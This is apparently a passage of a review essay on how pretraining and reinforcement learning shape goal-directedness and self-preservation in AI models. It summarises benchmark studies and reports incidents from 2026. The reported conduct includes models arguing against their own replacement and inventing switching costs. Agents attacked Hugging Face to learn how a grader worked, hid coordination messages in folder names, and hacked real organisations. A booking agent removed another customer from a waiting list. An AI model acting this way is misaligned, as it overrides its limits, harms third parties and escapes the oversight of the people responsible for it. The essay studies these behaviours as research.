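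### Better at acting, worse at predicting

The formula implies that the second stage should make the model worse at prediction. If people in a collection of text flatter 20% of the time, the pretrained model's expected log loss on that choice is 0.50. The model trained with β = 1 assigns flattery a probability of 65%, which raises the expected loss to 0.92.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared two families of pretrained models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions that developers had trained further on human preferences. Across nine collections of text, including encyclopedia articles, research papers and news, the further-trained versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token. They were worse even on conversations with chat assistants, the kind of text their training had prepared them to produce. Fine-tuning both versions on each collection didn't close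 the gap.

On text they had generated themselves, the further-trained models gave their top choice an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the pretrained models averaged well below 0.7. Li and colleagues also generated 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, using settings that made the overall variety of phrases similar. The most common ten-word phrase for each prompt appeared in about 60% of the further-trained models' answers on average. Answers to the same prompt often contained the same few phrases in the same order, with more varied text in between.

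If each token had a 1% chance of derailing an answer, 63% of 100-token answers would go wrong somewhere. Li and colleagues suggest that the models manage long answers by returning to familiar phrases, which lets them predict what they will write next. The researchers think any successful agent has to make its own future predictable in this way, whereas a predictor has to match the uncertainty in the text it models. They also think a network of fixed size can't do both equally well.

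The evidence that these models lose predictive skill is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. A model could repeat phrases because training raised their probability, without choosing them for what they make possible later. Li and colleagues also found that the further-trained models' internal activity was better at predicting tokens a few steps ahead, but they point out that these models write more predictable text to begin with. The experiment that suppressed "rabbit" in Claude's rhyming is stronger evidence of planning, because researchers changed the plan and the model adjusted what it wrote.

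### How hard models try

Success at a task depends on both ability and effort, so a high score doesn't show how strongly a model pursues a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to isolate effort by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

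In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging 16 measurements would cut that error to 0.2 cm. A random pair of blocks averages 15 cm. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm but builds ones averaging 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75, because it gained 1.5 cm over random pairs out of a possible 2 cm.

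Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and tested the parts of the task separately to estimate what each model could do. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and none showed full goal-directedness on the tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked fairly consistently across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a general tendency.

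The score is relative to the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short, which would compete with careful measuring, so a model with a low score might be pursuing a different goal. All eight models had been through the second stage of training, so the results can't show where the tendency came from. The models are also now well over a year old, so the results provide little evidence about how persistent current agents are.

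### Does more reward mean more self-preservation?

If Omohundro is right that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself, training a model to achieve outcomes might make it more inclined to protect itself. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that researchers at Palisade, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding could be part of the cause of self-protective behaviour.

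*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved during its later training. Each version received the same 76 prompts, which covered evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. Another language model judged whether each response showed the relevant behaviour.

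| Stage of training | Responses judged positive |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate rose early and then fell to less than half its starting value. Between the first version and the last, 13 responses stopped showing the behaviour and three began to. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though only that model's first and last versions were tested.

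This reinforcement learning rewarded answers that passed automatic checks, in subjects such as mathematics and code. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such checks give a model little reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone. The peak is the least reliable part of the result, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses there, compared with 88% for the final version. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, which could matter if later versions reason for longer before they answer. The drop may mean only that the model says such things less often, which could also happen if it had learned to pretend. The study begins after supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how the pretrained model would have behaved.

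*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) describes a second test, which doesn't ask models about their intentions. Each model sees the same benchmark scores twice, once in the role of a system that a company already uses and once in the role of the proposed replacement, which scores slightly better. A model that advises keeping the old system in the first role and switching in the second has favoured itself both times on identical data. Most of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. They tended to invent switching costs in the first role and dismiss them in the second.

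Qwen3-30B comes in two versions built on the same pretrained model. The ordinary version reversed its advice 76.6% of the time, and the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning did so 33.2% of the time. This contradicts a simple rule that more reinforcement learning produces more self-preservation. But when Migliarini and colleagues switched off reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B, without retraining it, its rate rose from 41.6% to 85.6%. Much of the gap between the two larger versions may therefore come from reasoning before answering, regardless of how reinforcement learning affected the model's preferences.

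A model could also fail this test for an innocent reason. If it imitates an advocate, it would reverse its advice just as a lawyer argues for whichever client is paying. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure shows what a model chooses but not why. A low reversal rate can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its advice only 3.5% of the time, but in a test using real products it often agreed to be replaced by models with worse scores.

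Imitation can produce self-preserving arguments without any reward for outcomes. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned to argue against their own replacement from supervised examples alone. When a user in a new scenario kept asking one of them for a short incident note, it kept recommending that the company retain it through a migration. The training examples were designed to teach this behaviour, so the result shows that imitation is enough to produce it, but not how much ordinary pretraining contributes.

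### The agents of summer 2026

In his blog post, Bengio blames both stages of training for a series of incidents in which AI agents broke rules to get results. Pretraining teaches a network to imitate people, whose writing reflects their goals, including survival and control over their circumstances. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to choose actions for their effects, and after training ends it keeps acting as though rewards were still coming. He presents these explanations as hypotheses. If they are right, larger models trained for longer will be better at finding actions that serve their goals, including harmful actions.

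The largest incident began in tests of hacking ability at OpenAI. Each agent was supposed to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code. According to Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, the agents found a way to calculate the codes without breaking in, but expected the automatic grader to inspect their records and reject them. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the grader worked. The grader checked only the secret code, so they could already have passed without the attack.

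The agents' behaviour fits the definition of goal-directedness used here better than anything in the benchmarks. They had been leaving messages for each other in a shared software service. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, they pursued the same end by a different means, writing messages in folder names.

An agent that has learned from reward to satisfy graders might well allow for a check that doesn't exist. Reward less obviously explains why some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. Bengio argues that cooperation is rational for agents whose goals overlap, which could explain the risks they took if they expected something in return. The agents may also have been imitating people, who make sacrifices for colleagues and write about it. Lu and Bengio suggest imitation as a cause of similar behaviour, in which AI systems break safety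 rules to protect other AI systems although this doesn't help with the user's task.

Lu and Bengio also give weight to causes outside the model, such as weak passwords, excessive permissions and poor monitoring. In three incidents at Anthropic, agents were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. The agents broke into real organisations while doing roughly what they had been asked. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. So training for results doesn't lead every model to carry on after such a discovery, and newer models don't always behave worse.

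These tests were unusual because hacking was the assigned task. In a more ordinary case, an Australian man asked his agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a place, so it removed the person at the front of the list, which moved the man up to third. An agent that optimized only for his position would have no reason to avoid this. The booking system would have prevented it by checking whose place was being cancelled.

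None of this evidence separates the effects of the two stages of training, because every agent had been through both. Separating them would require testing a model trained only to predict, and one trained only on examples, in the same situations with the same tools. A low rate of misconduct in the purely pretrained model would be hard to interpret, because that model might be too disorganised to complete the task.

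### What carries over to the Predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives much the same explanation as Bengio's post for why models acquire goals that nobody specified. It argues that models imitate human drives and that training on approval then amplifies those drives. The Predictor's design uses contextualized data to address imitation and consequence-invariant training to address reward.

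Which remedy matters more depends on which cause has the larger effect. If pretrained models already protect themselves as much as finished ones, removing reinforcement learning won't help much, and the design relies heavily on contextualization. If they don't, a predictor trained on ordinary text might already be fairly safe. Researchers could test this by training four small models, two on ordinary text and two on contextualized records, and then giving one of each pair reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Comparing the four would show the effect of each remedy and whether either works without the other.

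Li and colleagues' results somewhat support Bengio's decision to train the Predictor from scratch. A chatbot that has learned to please people has lost some predictive skill that fine-tuning didn't restore, though it would be a convenient starting point. The results don't count against starting from a purely pretrained model, which predicts text well. The objection to using that model is that it imitates people's claims.

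There are no comparable measurements of the Predictor itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* specifies what contextualization must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). Neither that article nor Lu and Bengio's paper reports a test of a prototype. The first use would be as a guardrail for other AI systems. The gym booking would be a reasonable early test, because the guardrail would have to recognise, before the agent acted, that moving one customer up the list meant removing another.
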